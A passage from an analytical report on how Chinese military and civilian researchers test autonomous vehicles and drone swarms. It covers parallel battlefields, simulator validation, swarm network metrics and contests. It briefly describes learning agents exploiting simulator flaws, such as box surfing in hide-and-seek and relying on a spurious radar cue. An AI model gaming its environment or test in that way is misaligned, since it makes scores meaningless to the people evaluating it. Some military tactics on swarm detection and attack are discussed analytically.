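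Li Li of Tsinghua University, Wang and others also applied it to testing cars. In a 2016 paper, they linked each traffic scenario to the tasks a vehicle must perform and the functions it needs for them, which helps testers trace a failed run to a particular function. In a 2019 article in *Science Robotics*, they described a continuing cycle of virtual and physical tests that uses earlier results to help choose harder tasks.

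The supply truck from the scenario library shows how such a cycle could work. With the earlier figures for gravel (a half-second reaction time and braking at 4 meters per second squared), the simulated truck stops from 60 kilometers per hour in 43 meters. The real truck takes 50 meters on the track. The engineers lower the simulated braking to 3.3 meters per second squared and run the library again. The simulated truck now hits a wreck that comes into view at 45 meters, which it had avoided before. The crew sets up that case on the track next.

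The Tsinghua and Michigan experiment placed simulated traffic around a real car and connected the two sites during a run. In full parallel testing, the physical results would also change the simulator.

Military researchers took up Wang's idea too. *Study on The Theory and Technology of Parallel Training*, by Dong, Guo and Yulong Wang, who all worked at the PLA's Academy of Army Armored Force in Beijing, proposed a training system with real, semi-physical and virtual layers. *Parallel Battlefield Test based on ACP Method* applies the idea to equipment trials. It argues that performance tests and in-service assessment cannot show how equipment would do in a real battle, and describes the parallel battlefield test as a new type of test carried out by "our army".

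That phrase is the most direct public evidence that the PLA has used parallel testing, but it is a general description. It does not identify the equipment or show that an appraisal board relied on the results.

### Digital twins and ordinary simulations

A digital twin is a virtual model of a particular object, updated with data from that object as it changes. An ordinary simulation usually represents a type of object and starts from values that an engineer has entered. For example, a simulation of one type of drone may assume that every battery lasts 40 minutes. A digital twin of drone number 17 uses that drone's voltage readings, so it can show that the drone's aging battery now lasts only 34 minutes.

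A digital twin must receive data from the real thing it models, but it doesn't need realistic graphics. A simulated battlefield that never receives data from a real one is an ordinary simulation, however detailed it is. A plain table of battery readings could be part of a twin.

*Digital twin battlefield* (Xiong and Li, 2025) proposes extending the digital twin idea to a whole battlefield. It argues that current combat simulations are slow to reflect the situation and cannot update their physical models. The proposed system has four layers and is meant mainly to help commanders make decisions.

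Unlike a digital twin of a drone, a digital twin of a battlefield has to include enemy forces, and the PLA can put sensors only on its own vehicles. The enemy's half of the model has to rely on reconnaissance and guesses about what the enemy will do, so much of it remains an ordinary simulation. The problem is smaller on a test range, where testers can put sensors on both sides' vehicles, although the opponent there is someone playing the enemy.

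### The parallel battlefield of Liu and colleagues

*Dynamic Testing Architecture of Intelligent Unmanned Systems Based on Parallel Battlefields* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the proposal most directly aimed at approving intelligent equipment. Two of its five authors, Dong and Guo, also took part in the armored force academy's work on parallel training. The paper calls existing test and appraisal methods inadequate for intelligent unmanned systems and proposes testing them throughout their lives.

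Their architecture combines a physical battlefield, a virtual one and a "cognitive" one, which usually means how people and machines perceive and judge a situation. Its first component keeps the physical and virtual battlefields closely matched, which requires sending data in both directions. Vehicles would have to report much of what CICC already tells testers to record, such as position, speed, battery voltage, camera images and lost radio messages. The virtual site could send back simulated opponents, new test conditions or revised software.

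Another component is a series of contests between red and blue forces, which in Chinese exercises normally represent the PLA and its opponent, respectively. Liu and colleagues pair the contests with improvements to the models. In the harbor example, blue might discover that the defenders always pursue the nearest boat and start using one boat as bait. Engineers would then retrain the defenders and hold another contest. The architecture also covers the transfer of results from simulation to reality, cooperation between people and machines, and central control of the tests.

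The final component is assessment and confidence analysis, which matters because most of the runs would be virtual and a board has to know how much it can learn from them about real equipment. A simple statistical correction, not taken from the paper, shows what such an analysis could do.

Suppose a vehicle succeeds in 14 of 20 field trials, or 70 percent. Testers repeat those 20 situations in the simulator, where it succeeds in 17, or 85 percent. In 10,000 other simulated runs, it succeeds 88 percent of the time. The simulated success rate was 15 percentage points too high in the matched runs, so the testers subtract 15 from 88 and estimate a field success rate of 73 percent.

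The value of the 10,000 runs depends on how well the simulator matches reality case by case. If it was wrong in only three of the 20 real trials, each time predicting success when the vehicle failed, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 33 field trials. But the simulator would also have predicted 17 successes if it had been wrong in seven trials, with five false successes and two false failures. The estimate would still be 73 percent, but it would be only as precise as one from 13 field trials, so the testers would have done better to use their 20 real trials alone.

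Liu and colleagues present their architecture as a reference for building a test system, with a feasibility analysis and recommendations for implementing it. Other work is also at the design stage. *Design of Intelligent System Test Environment Architecture Based on Data Evolution* (2025), by Du, Deng and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, argues that traditional architectures cannot handle the variety of resources, data and controls in tests of intelligent systems. *Thoughts and Explorations on the Construction of Digital Parallel Battlefield*, by Qian, Wang and Lu, finds gaps between current capabilities and what a digital parallel battlefield needs.

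### How to check a simulator

Like the equipment, a simulator needs to be validated by checking that its results match reality closely enough for a stated use. A simulator may be good enough for testing whether a truck stays on a road but useless for testing whether the truck's camera recognizes a mine.

The CICC testing standard requires a high-fidelity simulator but has no step for validating it. It does require the final report to compare results across stages, which can reveal a problem afterward. Suppose threat assessment scores 0.92 in digital simulation, 0.90 with hardware in the loop and 0.65 in the field. The drop in the field could come from the sensors, the enemy's behavior or the source of ground truth, because all three changed at once. To find the cause, testers could recreate the field trial in the simulator and replace one simulated element at a time with its field counterpart,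 starting with the recorded sensor data.

They also have to keep calibration separate from validation. Calibration means adjusting the model until it fits some measurements. In the truck example, the engineers attributed the 50-meter stopping distance to weaker braking. But the truck would also stop in 50 meters if it actually braked at 4 meters per second squared and took 0.92 seconds to react, so both versions fit the one measurement.

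A run at another speed can distinguish the simulator version with weak braking from the one with a slow reaction. From 30 kilometers per hour, the first stops in 14.6 meters and the second in 16.3. The crew should make both predictions before the run. If it then adjusts the simulator to fit the new result as well, it needs another run to validate the change.

For image recognition, testers can photograph a real scene, build the same scene in the simulator and give both pictures to the network. Its errors should match as well as its average scores. If the network misses tanks under trees in the real pictures but tanks in shadow in the simulated ones, fixing the errors on simulated pictures may not reduce the errors on real ones.

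Simulated people and enemies are harder to validate than brakes or cameras. In *Method for Testing and Evaluating Intelligence Level of Virtual Forces Based on Operational Experiments*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat the intelligence of these virtual forces as key to whether a simulated battle is credible, and write that no system existed for testing it. Their method puts virtual forces into changing battles and measures how well they complete tasks, how well and efficiently they reason, and how they adapt. It then assigns them one of nine intelligence levels.

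This would help testers avoid an opponent that is too easy to beat. Even a high-level opponent could be unrealistic, though, because a virtual force could fight very well in a way no real enemy would. Testers would have to compare its choices with those of human crews in exercises, or with records of real operations where they have any.

### Training and testing in the same simulator

A high score means little when developers train a system in the same simulator that testers use to judge it. Suppose every simulated attacker in the harbor scenarios switches on its radar a minute before attacking. A learning system may learn to recognize attacks by the radar signal. It would then score 98 percent in new scenarios from the same simulator, because those attackers also use their radar, but it would miss a real enemy that kept its radar off.

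Holding back some scenarios for the test does not solve this problem if the same faulty rule produced all of them. More runs do not help either, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the system performs against attackers that switch on their radar.

Learning systems can also exploit errors in a simulation that its designers never noticed. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI described software agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. Some agents learned to "surf" over walls on boxes, because the simulation let them move a box while standing on it. The researchers could see this on a screen, but a similar exploit in a threat-assessment system might appear only as a high score.

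The CICC procedure does not rule out this kind of error. It uses digital simulation both to test algorithms and to improve them quickly, and it does not require a separate simulator for each. The hardware-in-the-loop test also uses simulated data and, for threat prediction, repeats the threat scenarios from the first stage. A mistake about how enemies behave can therefore pass both stages before anyone tries the system in the field.

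Red-blue contests reduce the danger if blue keeps finding new tactics. But if both sides learn only from each other in one simulator, they may become very good at tactics that work only there. *Research on Construction Method of Digital-Intelligent Parallel Battlefield for Air Defense* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Air Force Engineering University, proposes a single environment for research, combat, testing, practical operation and training. Sharing it would save money and make results easier to compare, but a mistake in the common model could affect a system's design, its test results and its crews' habits.

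One common remedy is to vary the simulator during training. Engineers can change the braking, light and sensor noise from run to run so that the system cannot depend on one exact value for any of them. This works only for things they think of varying. If they wrongly assume that attackers use radar, every version of the simulator will contain that mistake.

Testers therefore need evidence that the developers did not use. They could withhold a set of field recordings from the developers, or have another team build a second simulator without sharing the first one's enemy models. If a system scores 98 percent in its training simulator and 70 percent in the second, it may have learned a peculiarity of the first, or the second may be wrong. A few field trials of the cases where the two simulators give different results would show which explanation is right.

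## Testing drone swarms

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate among themselves without a central controller. *Recent development of unmanned aerial vehicle swarms* (Jia, Tian and Li, 2020) compares swarms to flocks of birds and schools of fish. Each animal senses only what is near it and follows simple rules, and the group's coordinated movement emerges from these individual actions. Testing a single drone would therefore reveal little about how the swarm behaves.

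Detecting stealth aircraft is a military example. Their shape reflects radar energy away from the radar that sent it, but a group of drones can pick up that energy if one drone transmits and others receive from different directions. A drone that carries only a receiver can't do this alone. In their 2020 review of swarm testing, Liang and colleagues at the Air Force Engineering University report from their own earlier work that the distances and angles between the drones strongly affect detection. They also report that one transmitter with four receivers generally works well.

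Suppose each drone's receiver has a 30 percent chance of catching an echo as the aircraft passes. If the four drones spread out so that their chances are independent, at least one catches an echo 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). If they bunch up, they all catch the same echo or all miss it, and the figure stays at 30 percent. Inspecting the drones individually can't show which result to expect, because they are identical in both cases. Testers have to fly the group to see whether it takes up good positions and holds them as the target moves.

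### Network, algorithm and capability

Liang and colleagues consider single-drone testing a mature field and do not cover it. Their research proposal divides swarm testing into three parts, which the right-hand column applies to the radar example.

| Part | What testers examine | In the radar example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Links, delays, power use, resistance to losses | Can the receivers still report after the enemy shoots some drones down? |
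| Algorithm | Correctness, speed, reliability, portability, explainability | Does the software choose good positions? |
| Capability | What the whole group achieves against an opponent | Does the group find the aircraft? |

They want testers to judge the whole swarm's capability as it changes and against an opponent. They reject splitting a swarm into parts and adding up the results, which is largely how CICC's scoring standard works.

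Their evaluation of algorithms has at least four steps. Evaluators choose indicators for a particular kind of combat, then build datasets from real scenes labeled by people and simulated scenes labeled by a computer. Next they run the algorithm in simulation, including under extreme conditions. They then run operational tests to find where it works well, where it works badly and which inputs make it fail. For deep learning, the review cites a 2018 group standard that the National University of Defense Technology helped to draft.

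The review also gives a formula for scoring algorithms that search an area for enemy targets, with lower scores being better. The formula adds up each drone's distance from its next target over the whole search, giving more weight to later moments and to drones that started far away. It then compares the total length of the routes with the shortest possible total.

This formula counts the number of drones twice, because it sums over all drones and also includes a factor for how many take part. A swarm twice as large that searches the same area in half the time would get a score twice as bad, if its drones were at similar distances from their targets and flew equally efficient routes. The formula could help an engineer choose between two algorithms for the same swarm, but it would be a poor guide to how large the swarm should be.

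### Measuring resistance to losses

For the network, Liang and colleagues start by giving each drone an influence, S:

Sᵢ = (k₁dᵢ + k₂eᵢ) / Σⱼ(k₁dⱼ + k₂eⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the number of drones linked to drone i, and eᵢ is the share of the network's efficiency lost if drone i is removed. A network is efficient if messages need few relays to get from one drone to another. Experts set the weights k₁ and k₂. Dividing by the total makes the drones' influences add up to 1.

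The measure of resistance is the entropy of these influences:

D = −Σ Sᵢ ln Sᵢ

If one drone had all the influence, D would be 0, and an enemy who found that drone could cripple the swarm. In a swarm of 100 drones, D would reach its maximum of about 4.605 (ln 100) if all the drones had equal influence.

The researchers tried the measure on two simulated networks. Each had 100 drones at random positions, with a link between any two in radio range. The first network scored 4.4094 and the second 4.4863. They then removed drones, either at random or in a deliberate attack, and counted the drones in the largest group still connected. Both networks broke up much faster under deliberate attack, but the second always kept the larger connected group.

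Both scores are close to the maximum, equivalent to networks in which about 82 and 89 drones share the influence equally (e^4.4094 and e^4.4863). So the experiment compared two networks in which influence was spread fairly evenly, and the one that held together better scored higher.

That is weak evidence for the measure, because a coin toss would have had a 50% chance of ranking the two networks correctly. Ten correct rankings in ten pairs would be much more convincing, since the chance of getting that by coin toss is about one in a thousand. The second network may also have had more links. Liang and colleagues don't compare D with a simpler measure, such as the average number of links per drone, which might have predicted the same result.

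A network can also get the highest possible score and still be fragile. For example, 100 drones could be evenly spaced in a circle, each in radio range of only its two neighbors. Every drone would have the same influence, whatever weights the experts choose, so D would be 4.605, higher than for either network in the experiment. But an enemy could split the swarm into two groups of 49 by shooting down two drones on opposite sides. A swarm in which every drone is in radio range of every other also scores 4.605, but it would stay connected after any two losses. D measures how evenly the drones share influence, so testers would need a separate measure of how many losses the network can take.

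The weights cause problems in less regular networks because the formula adds a number of links, which might be 9, to a fraction below 1. The number of links will dominate the result unless the experts allow for the difference in scale. In *A Capability Evaluation for Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Combat Based on Cloud Model*, Zhang, Cao and Gong (2025) criticize expert weighting as arbitrary, but also say that weights calculated from data can be unrealistic. Two of them work at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences.

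The CICC scoring standard has two more direct indices for a network under attack. One is the number of links among the surviving drones divided by the number of links in the whole group. The other is the time the survivors need to form a connected network that can carry out the task.

The two indices can give opposite impressions. Suppose two clusters of ten drones are fully linked internally, and a single relay drone joins them through one link to each cluster. If the enemy destroys the relay, 90 of the 92 links remain, so the swarm keeps 98 percent of its links even though the clusters can no longer communicate with each other. The recovery time would reveal the failure, because it is measured until the clusters reconnect, but the standard sets no maximum for it.

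### The four gaps of 2020

Liang and colleagues knew of Chinese swarm flights. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company, had shown drones launching in quick succession, assembling in the air, dividing up targets and encircling them. But the review judged that Chinese research on evaluating how swarms cooperate in combat was "basically blank". It named four gaps with the United States:

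- China had no theory or methods for testing and evaluating swarms in simulation.
- It had almost no general standards for such tests.
- It had no general test environment, because teams kept building their own for particular scenarios and algorithms.
- It had no method for evaluating how well a swarm cooperates in combat.

The United States was ahead mainly in organizing and funding the work. It had adopted a framework for testing unmanned autonomous systems in 2011, but the review found no mature public results there either and described the whole field as being at an early stage.

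The gap in standards has narrowed the most. *Research on the Comprehensive Test Standard for UAV Swarm* (He, Shu and colleagues, February 2025) still found that test procedures and methods were not uniform and that no system of standards existed. The paper, from the China Aero-Polytechnology Establishment, an aviation standards institute, proposed 21 categories of standards, including one for tests of emergent capabilities. CICC published its voluntary standards seven months later. Its scoring standard mentions emergence only in its description of the top grade and has no index for it. There is no open evidence that PLA appraisal boards use the CICC standards or the proposed categories.

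There has been some progress on test environments. For example, He and colleagues propose linking real drones, simulators and computer models at different sites into one test range. They also describe a flight platform that uses small, cheap drones, because they don't think simulation can reproduce swarm tactics accurately enough. Each drone records its position and attitude with a time stamp, so testers can replay the whole flight. CICC's other standard describes staged trials for groups of vehicles. Researchers from two PLA units took part in the simulated swarm battles that Shi and colleagues published in 2024. None of this work shows that the PLA has the shared, general environment called for in the 2020 review.

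Researchers have published many other methods but have not settled on one. *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing indicators into basic and composite types and suggests how to design new ones for key swarm technologies.

In *基于任务可靠性的无人集群作战试验方案设计*, Wang Jingyu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present a method from the National University of Defense Technology for planning operational tests of swarms. They write that such tests are expensive and slow. Their method models how reliably a swarm would complete reconnaissance, strike and combined missions, then searches for test plans that balance reliability against cost. For example, if plan A costs 10 million yuan and has an 80 percent chance of success, plan B costs 12 million and has a 90 percent chance, and plan C costs 13 million and has an 85 percent chance,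 planners can discard C because B is cheaper and more reliable. They then choose between A and B.

This helps a test base avoid wasting an expensive trial. But an appraisal board learns little from a mission that almost any swarm would complete. It might prefer a harder trial with a 50 percent chance of success if the result would distinguish a good swarm from a mediocre one.

It is less clear that the gap in evaluating cooperation has narrowed. 李, 杨 and colleagues (2026), in *基于GraphRAG的无人机集群作战效能评估*, still describe the lack of a way to evaluate the swarm from simulated battles. They propose using GraphRAG, which retrieves information from a network of linked facts for a language model. One of the four co-authors works at an Army equipment representative office in Beijing, so the paper has at least a personal link to the side of the PLA that oversees contracts.

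### What the newer studies measured

张, 张 and colleagues (2026), most of them at the National University of Defense Technology, give the most numerical detail in *基于优化 XGBoost 的无人机集群作战效能评估及分析*. They chose 14 indicators of a swarm's equipment, coordination and ability to carry out missions, and ran 700 simulated battles between red and blue forces. They scored the swarm's effectiveness in each battle from 0 to 1 by combining the share of drones that survived with the share of targets destroyed.

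They then trained a model on 80 percent of the battles to predict this score from the 14 indicators, and tested it on the rest. The model, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. It explained about two thirds of the variation in effectiveness (R² = 0.672). Random forest, another method based on decision trees, had an R² of 0.620, and the weakest of the four alternatives had 0.330.

The model's lead over random forest is smaller than it appears. Its typical error was 8.78, compared with 8.85 for random forest, apparently in percentage points. If both models were tested on the same battles, these errors would imply an R² of about 0.667 for random forest.

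The researchers used Shapley values to measure how much each indicator contributed to the model's predictions. Four of the 14 accounted for 57.53 percent of the total contribution, and adaptability to the environment contributed most. Predicted effectiveness fell as one strike indicator, apparently the number of munitions, rose. Extra munitions may in fact reduce effectiveness in the simulation. But this indicator is strongly correlated (0.75) with another measured in seconds, so the model may not separate their effects reliably. A designer should rerun the simulation with only the munitions changed before deciding to reduce their number.

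All the data came from a stock-and-flow simulation, which treats a battle as quantities that rise and fall, such as the number of surviving drones. Such a model can estimate how a larger swarm or better sensors would affect losses, but it doesn't normally give each drone a position, so it is poorly suited to showing whether four receivers spread out or bunch up. A study from the Air Force Engineering University also depends on simulation. In *Intelligent Assessment Method for MAV/UAV Collaborative Combat Effectiveness*, Zhao Zijun, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on simulated missions by piloted aircraft and drones.

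Two other simulation studies look more closely at interaction between drones. *Intelligent evaluation of robustness of unmanned swarms in cooperative sensing scenario* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) models cooperation as a hawk-dove game, which biologists use for contests where each animal either fights over a resource or gives way. It examines how the swarm copes with different kinds of attack, using indicators for the swarm, its surroundings and the task results.

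The other study, *面向无人集群协同的通信模型影响机理与评估* (2026), compares five swarm algorithms in a detailed simulation of radio traffic. Delays make drones act on old information, and lost messages leave them without information about some neighbors. Either problem can make coordination fail, and some algorithms are much more sensitive than others.

A test of one radio link can miss this problem because a drone in a swarm may depend on several links at once. If each link loses 10 percent of its messages, a drone linked only to its operator still receives 90 percent of them. A drone that needs an update from each of six neighbors receives all six only 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶), if the losses are independent. It therefore works with incomplete information almost half the time, even though every radio performs as it did in the bench test.

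### When size, losses and tactics all vary

No open Chinese study appears to report flight trials that varied the size of the swarm, its losses and the enemy's tactics together. Testing four swarm sizes, four levels of loss and five enemy tactics, for example, would involve 80 combinations. Supporting a 95 percent success rate for each combination would require 59 flights without a failure, or 4,720 swarm flights in total.

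Swarm networks can fail abruptly, so testers who save flights by assuming that results change gradually between tested conditions could miss a failure. In a very large swarm spread at random over a flat area, a connected group can span the whole swarm only if each drone has more than about 4.5 neighbors in radio range on average. Suppose the average starts at 6. After random losses of 10 percent, it is 5.4, and most of the surviving drones can still communicate. After losses of 30 percent, it is 4.2, and the network breaks into pieces. The change is less sharp in a swarm of 100, but a successful trial at 10 percent losses would still give little warning of communication problems at 30 percent.

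Results from small trials are harder to apply to larger swarms. He and colleagues call a swarm small if it has fewer than 64 drones and very large if it has more than 512. In three sample battles that 张 and colleagues print, the aircraft-count indicator is 24, 8 and 8. If eight drones fly close together, each may be in range of all the others, so the group stays connected however many it loses. A swarm of 500 spread over a wide area has to pass messages through relays, which an enemy can look for.

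The survivors can also fly closer together to restore their links. In the radar example, however, this brings the receivers back toward the bunched formation, where the chance of detection falls from 76 to 30 percent. An enemy who notices this could shoot down a few drones to make the rest close up, then send in the stealth aircraft. Testing the network and detection separately would not reveal this tactic, because it works only when the swarm has to repair its network and search for the aircraft at the same time.

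## Military-sponsored competitions as tests

Chinese researchers test swarms mostly in simulation, but the PLA also sponsors contests in which universities, institutes and companies try their machines and software on the same tasks. Marcus Clay, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, describes several in *The PLA's AI Competitions* (The Diplomat, 2020). Clay thinks they bring new people and ideas into weapons development. They also let judges compare rival systems directly, which an appraisal of one firm's product does not.

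### The Army's ground contest

The Army's contest for ground robots, 跨越险阻, has several English names, including "Conquer Obstacle" and "Overcoming Obstacles". According to The Diplomat, the idea goes back to a contest created in 2014 by the General Armaments Department, which then managed PLA equipment. An officer in the department said one aim was to verify the vehicles' "battlefield adaptability".

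The Army's equipment department has sponsored the contest since 2016. Army Recognition's *Chinese army to organize Unmanned Ground System Challenge Conquer Obstacle 2016* (2016) gives details of that year's contest. *China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* (2018), a news item that cites China's defense ministry, gives the entry figures for 2018. A CSET survey of contest announcements covers the 2023 edition.

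| Edition | Site | Entrants | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Tahe in Heilongjiang, then Beijing | 73 teams from 44 organizations, with 22 teams in the final | Field missions, urban search and reconnaissance, mountain transport |
| 2018 | Changping district, Beijing | 136 teams under 61 lead organizations | Rough-terrain driving, reconnaissance, joint blockade by air and ground robots, animal-like robots |
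| 2020, postponed to 2021 | Not stated | Not stated | Planned events included reconnaissance and strike by mixed swarms |
| 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | A scenario contest, a concept contest and an algorithm contest |

The number of teams nearly doubled between 2016 and 2018, which shows growing interest but is not evidence that the robots improved. The organizers also doubled the number of groups from five to ten and changed the tasks, and the public accounts include no scores or finishing rates for either year. The 2016 winners included teams from the PLA Military Transportation University and the equipment maker Sunward. That year's 22 finalists were split into five groups, so a group champion had beaten only three or four other finalists on average.

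The 2023 edition, the fifth, is the latest that CSET's survey lists. Judges may be able to score its concept and algorithm contests without watching a vehicle drive, so even full results would be hard to compare with those from 2016.

### Contests for swarms and air combat

The Air Force's research academy and China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) run the main swarm contest, 无人争锋. They held the first in 2018 at a CETC industrial park in Laishui, Hebei, and the second in Xi'an. The Diplomat does not report the scores or how many swarms completed their tasks. CSET lists an "Uncrewed Supremacy" challenge from recent years that is probably the same series, but describes only its aims.

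The Air Force Engineering University ran a separate drone contest, with about 100 teams in 2018 and 112 in 2019. The tasks included recognizing several targets, avoiding collisions and fighting two against two.

More is public about the tasks in "Game of Huashan", a 2023 contest on defeating small swarms. Teams had to strike targets precisely, intercept drones along a route and jointly encircle an opponent. The contest also included a head-to-head duel as a demonstration. The rules gave the algorithms real-time target positions and no other target data. This makes the comparison of tactics fairer, because a team gains no advantage from a better camera. However, winning does not show that an algorithm can fight when its own sensors lose the target.

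世界机器人大赛 (2023), a civilian robot contest, published fuller rules for its swarm event. Teams first attempted seven simulated tasks, such as flying in formation and crossing a bridge in a new formation. Eight teams that completed at least four tasks advanced to a battle over a mock urban area of 5 by 2 kilometers, with five ground vehicles and ten drones on each side. The battle took place in simulation while standard physical vehicles reproduced the moves. Using standard vehicles prevents a richer team from winning by buying better motors. But if the vehicles only repeat moves worked out in simulation, the physical part tests whether they can carry out those moves but not whether the algorithm can handle data from real sensors.

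In a head-to-head contest, the result also depends on who enters. Swarm A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. In a knockout among the three, whichever swarm sits out the first match wins, because it then meets the one swarm it can beat. A round-robin would reveal this cycle, but not how any of the three would do against an enemy that fights differently.

### One contest from an entrant's side

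The best-documented Chinese contest for driverless vehicles, the Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge, is civilian. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research, has sponsored it since 2009. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles* (2023) reports that seven groups entered the first edition, including one from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The cars had to avoid obstacles, obey a traffic light and reach the finish without a collision.

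By 2016 the contest was much harder. *TiEV* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2018) describes how Tongji University's electric car performed in Changshu in 2016 and 2017. One course was about 12 kilometers of fast road with more than ten tasks, and the other was about 3 kilometers of urban road with more than 20.

Teams learned the exact locations of the tasks only 30 minutes before the start, so they had to map the roads in advance. The format was a reasonable test of whether a car could handle a tunnel, a pedestrian or a blocked road without special preparation for that spot. It was a weaker test of driving in unfamiliar terrain, where a military vehicle might have no lane map.

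The judges scored the cars on completed tasks, traffic violations and time. Tongji's car finished the contest in both years and passed most of the tasks without human help. Zhao and colleagues do not give the penalty for human intervention or say how many other cars finished.

Their car finished 11th of 25 in 2016 and 13th of 28 in 2017, beating 58 percent and then 56 percent of its rivals. The ranks cannot show whether the car improved, because its rivals may have improved just as much. The number of tasks it completed each year would be a better measure of improvement, if the organizers kept the tasks equally difficult.

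The failures the team reported are more informative than its rank. The software treated warning triangles and cones as ordinary obstacles, although a human driver would understand that the road ahead was blocked. A map error of a few meters could also mislead the car. The planner constantly searched for a better path, so it sometimes turned the wheel abruptly. The team solved this by holding the next stretch of the path constant, which kept the car stable at up to 60 kilometers per hour. That was the contest's highest speed limit, so the result provides little evidence about stability at higher speeds.

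### Scoring how well a vehicle drives

The Future Challenge also gave researchers data for developing evaluation methods. *Research on the quantitative evaluation system for unmanned ground vehicles* describes a video system that a group from the Beijing Institute of Technology built at the first contest to monitor the vehicles from all sides. The group then scored the vehicles using fuzzy evaluation and weights set by experts.

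They wanted to judge whether a vehicle finished each task and how well it performed. *The FUZZY-AHP evaluation method for unmanned ground vehicles* warns that scoring teams only on whether they complete tasks encourages them to drive too cautiously. This had already happened in the United States. *Research on an Intelligent Behavior Evaluation System for Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2018) notes that some teams in DARPA's 2007 city race stopped and waited for a clear gap instead of dealing with dense traffic.

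A competition might deduct 20 points for a violation and one point for each minute. Merging into traffic with a 25 percent risk of a violation would then lose a team five points on average, while waiting three minutes for a gap would lose it three. A sensible team would program its car to wait, but the same car would also wait three minutes at a junction on a supply route under fire.

In *Evaluation of the intelligent behaviors of unmanned ground vehicles* (2014), Sun Yang, Xiong Guangming and Chen Huiyan applied a refined version of fuzzy scoring to the 2011 contest. Experts could give a range when comparing the importance of two abilities, for example by rating one three to five times as important as the other. The method produced a score for each ability as well as a total, so a team could see where its vehicle was weak.

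The 2018 study goes further by comparing the vehicle's actual path with an ideal one. It calculates a Lyapunov exponent, a number from chaos theory that normally describes how fast two paths separate. The exponent is about 0.69 per second (ln 2) if the gap between the paths doubles every second, and zero if the gap stays the same. A vehicle that drives steadily one meter to the left of the ideal path would therefore look stable on this measure even if it were partly off the road, so judges also need to measure the gap.

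To combine the results, the study scores each vehicle by how closely it matches the best value on each index. Like CICC's weights, this method is better for ranking vehicles than for deciding whether any of them is good enough.

Another idea from the 2018 study is to vary how much information a vehicle receives beforehand. At a junction, testers can give it the locations of the traffic signs, the types of signs, or nothing. By running all three versions, they could find out how much the vehicle's success depends on advance information.

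*基于多专家信息融合Fuzzy-EAHP的地面无人平台自主能力评估方法* has since applied similar scoring to rougher ground. It adds off-road mobility and resistance to interference as criteria, and accounts for each expert's level of expertise. The new criteria suit a military vehicle better than criteria based on traffic signs, but the method is a research proposal, and there is no public evidence that the Army's judges use it.

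### Pilots, rules and faulty targets

A student contest in Shanghai on September 12 and 13, 2026, drew 339 teams from 157 institutions. For the contest's first edition, the national aeronautics and ordnance societies listed a bureau of the Central Military Commission's mobilization department among the guiding bodies (中国航空学会、中国兵工学会, 2025). The contest is a form of defense education, and the PLA does not use it to select equipment.

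The organizers gave autonomy more weight in 2026. PLA Daily's *“智”汇青春 “志”铸国防* (2026) says three events emphasized it, but describes a student in one of them steering a ground vehicle toward its target with a joystick. In 中国青年报's *AI赛场淬炼青年志* (2026), the chief judge of that event said that military and police schools were better at operating drones, while universities were stronger in programming. A school could therefore do well with ordinary software and a very good pilot. To test the software separately from the pilot's skill, organizers could have the same pilots operate every team's machine, or ban remote control for part of the event.

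Some teams tuned their equipment to the rules. In an event where pilots controlled drones by optical fiber, one team strapped its drone to a board carried on the back, so the drone could take off within five seconds of reaching the launch point. The 2025 rules scored this event on hits and time, and in 2026 the team won a first prize. Soldiers might well want a faster launch too, but the April 2026 rule book specifies a 300-gram sandbag as the payload, and a drone designed for that weight might not fly well with a heavier load.

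Many teams got full marks in the fiber event, according to Guangming Daily's *他们的活力和韧劲，是科创最珍贵的底色* (2026). Each team had five targets. A team whose drones each hit 80 percent of the time would hit all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so five hits do not reliably distinguish it from a team that almost never misses.

The targets could also fail to register hits. A coach told the newspaper that his team's first two shots at a target drone were accurate, but the drone did not release the smoke that signals a hit. The team adjusted its settings, fired again and still got full marks. With less time left, it might have lost points because of the faulty target. Adjusting the settings after accurate shots could also have made its aim worse. A camera pointed at the target would give judges an independent record.

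### How often the best vehicle wins

A field contest gives each vehicle only a few runs, so luck can decide the winner. Suppose 20 equally good vehicles each attempt ten tasks, with a 70 percent chance of completing each one. The chance that at least one vehicle completes nine or ten is 96 percent. That vehicle's owners could truthfully advertise a success rate of at least 90 percent, but in a second contest it would probably complete about seven tasks.

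Running every vehicle on the same tasks makes them easier to compare, because judges can ignore the tasks that two vehicles both passed or both failed. If vehicle A completes 15 of 20 tasks and vehicle B completes 12, A may have passed five tasks that B failed, while B passed two that A failed. If the vehicles were equally good, A would win at least five of those seven tasks 23 percent of the time, so this three-task lead is fairly weak evidence that A is better. A board interested in the winner should test it again on new tasks and estimate its performance from those results alone.

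Contests between algorithms can avoid this problem because computers can repeat a duel thousands of times. The Air Force's first "Tianxing Cup," which pitted air combat algorithms against each other, had 306 registered teams. The results of repeated duels would still depend on how realistic the simulated aircraft are.

### From winning to procurement

Several contests offer winners a path toward procurement. The Air Force reportedly gives technologies that win its swarm contest priority in preliminary research. According to a notice quoted by CSET, promising technologies from a 2025 contest on cooperation between air, surface and underwater drones are to receive further development, and promising equipment is to receive fast-track priority. Winners of a flight test for ultra-low-cost drones "may enter procurement lists".

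These are promises, and open sources do not appear to document a contest result that led to a named contract, standard or test site. In 2020 CETC showed a working swarm that struck ground targets. Clay infers that part of it may have come from the swarm contest, but notes that more official information is needed. Army Recognition's *AirShow China 2018* (2018) reported that Sunward displayed a new eight-wheeled unmanned vehicle two years after its 2016 win, but the display is not evidence of a sale. CSET lists a procurement notice that names the leading bidders for an AI challenge platform, but that contract is for building a contest rather than buying a winning system.

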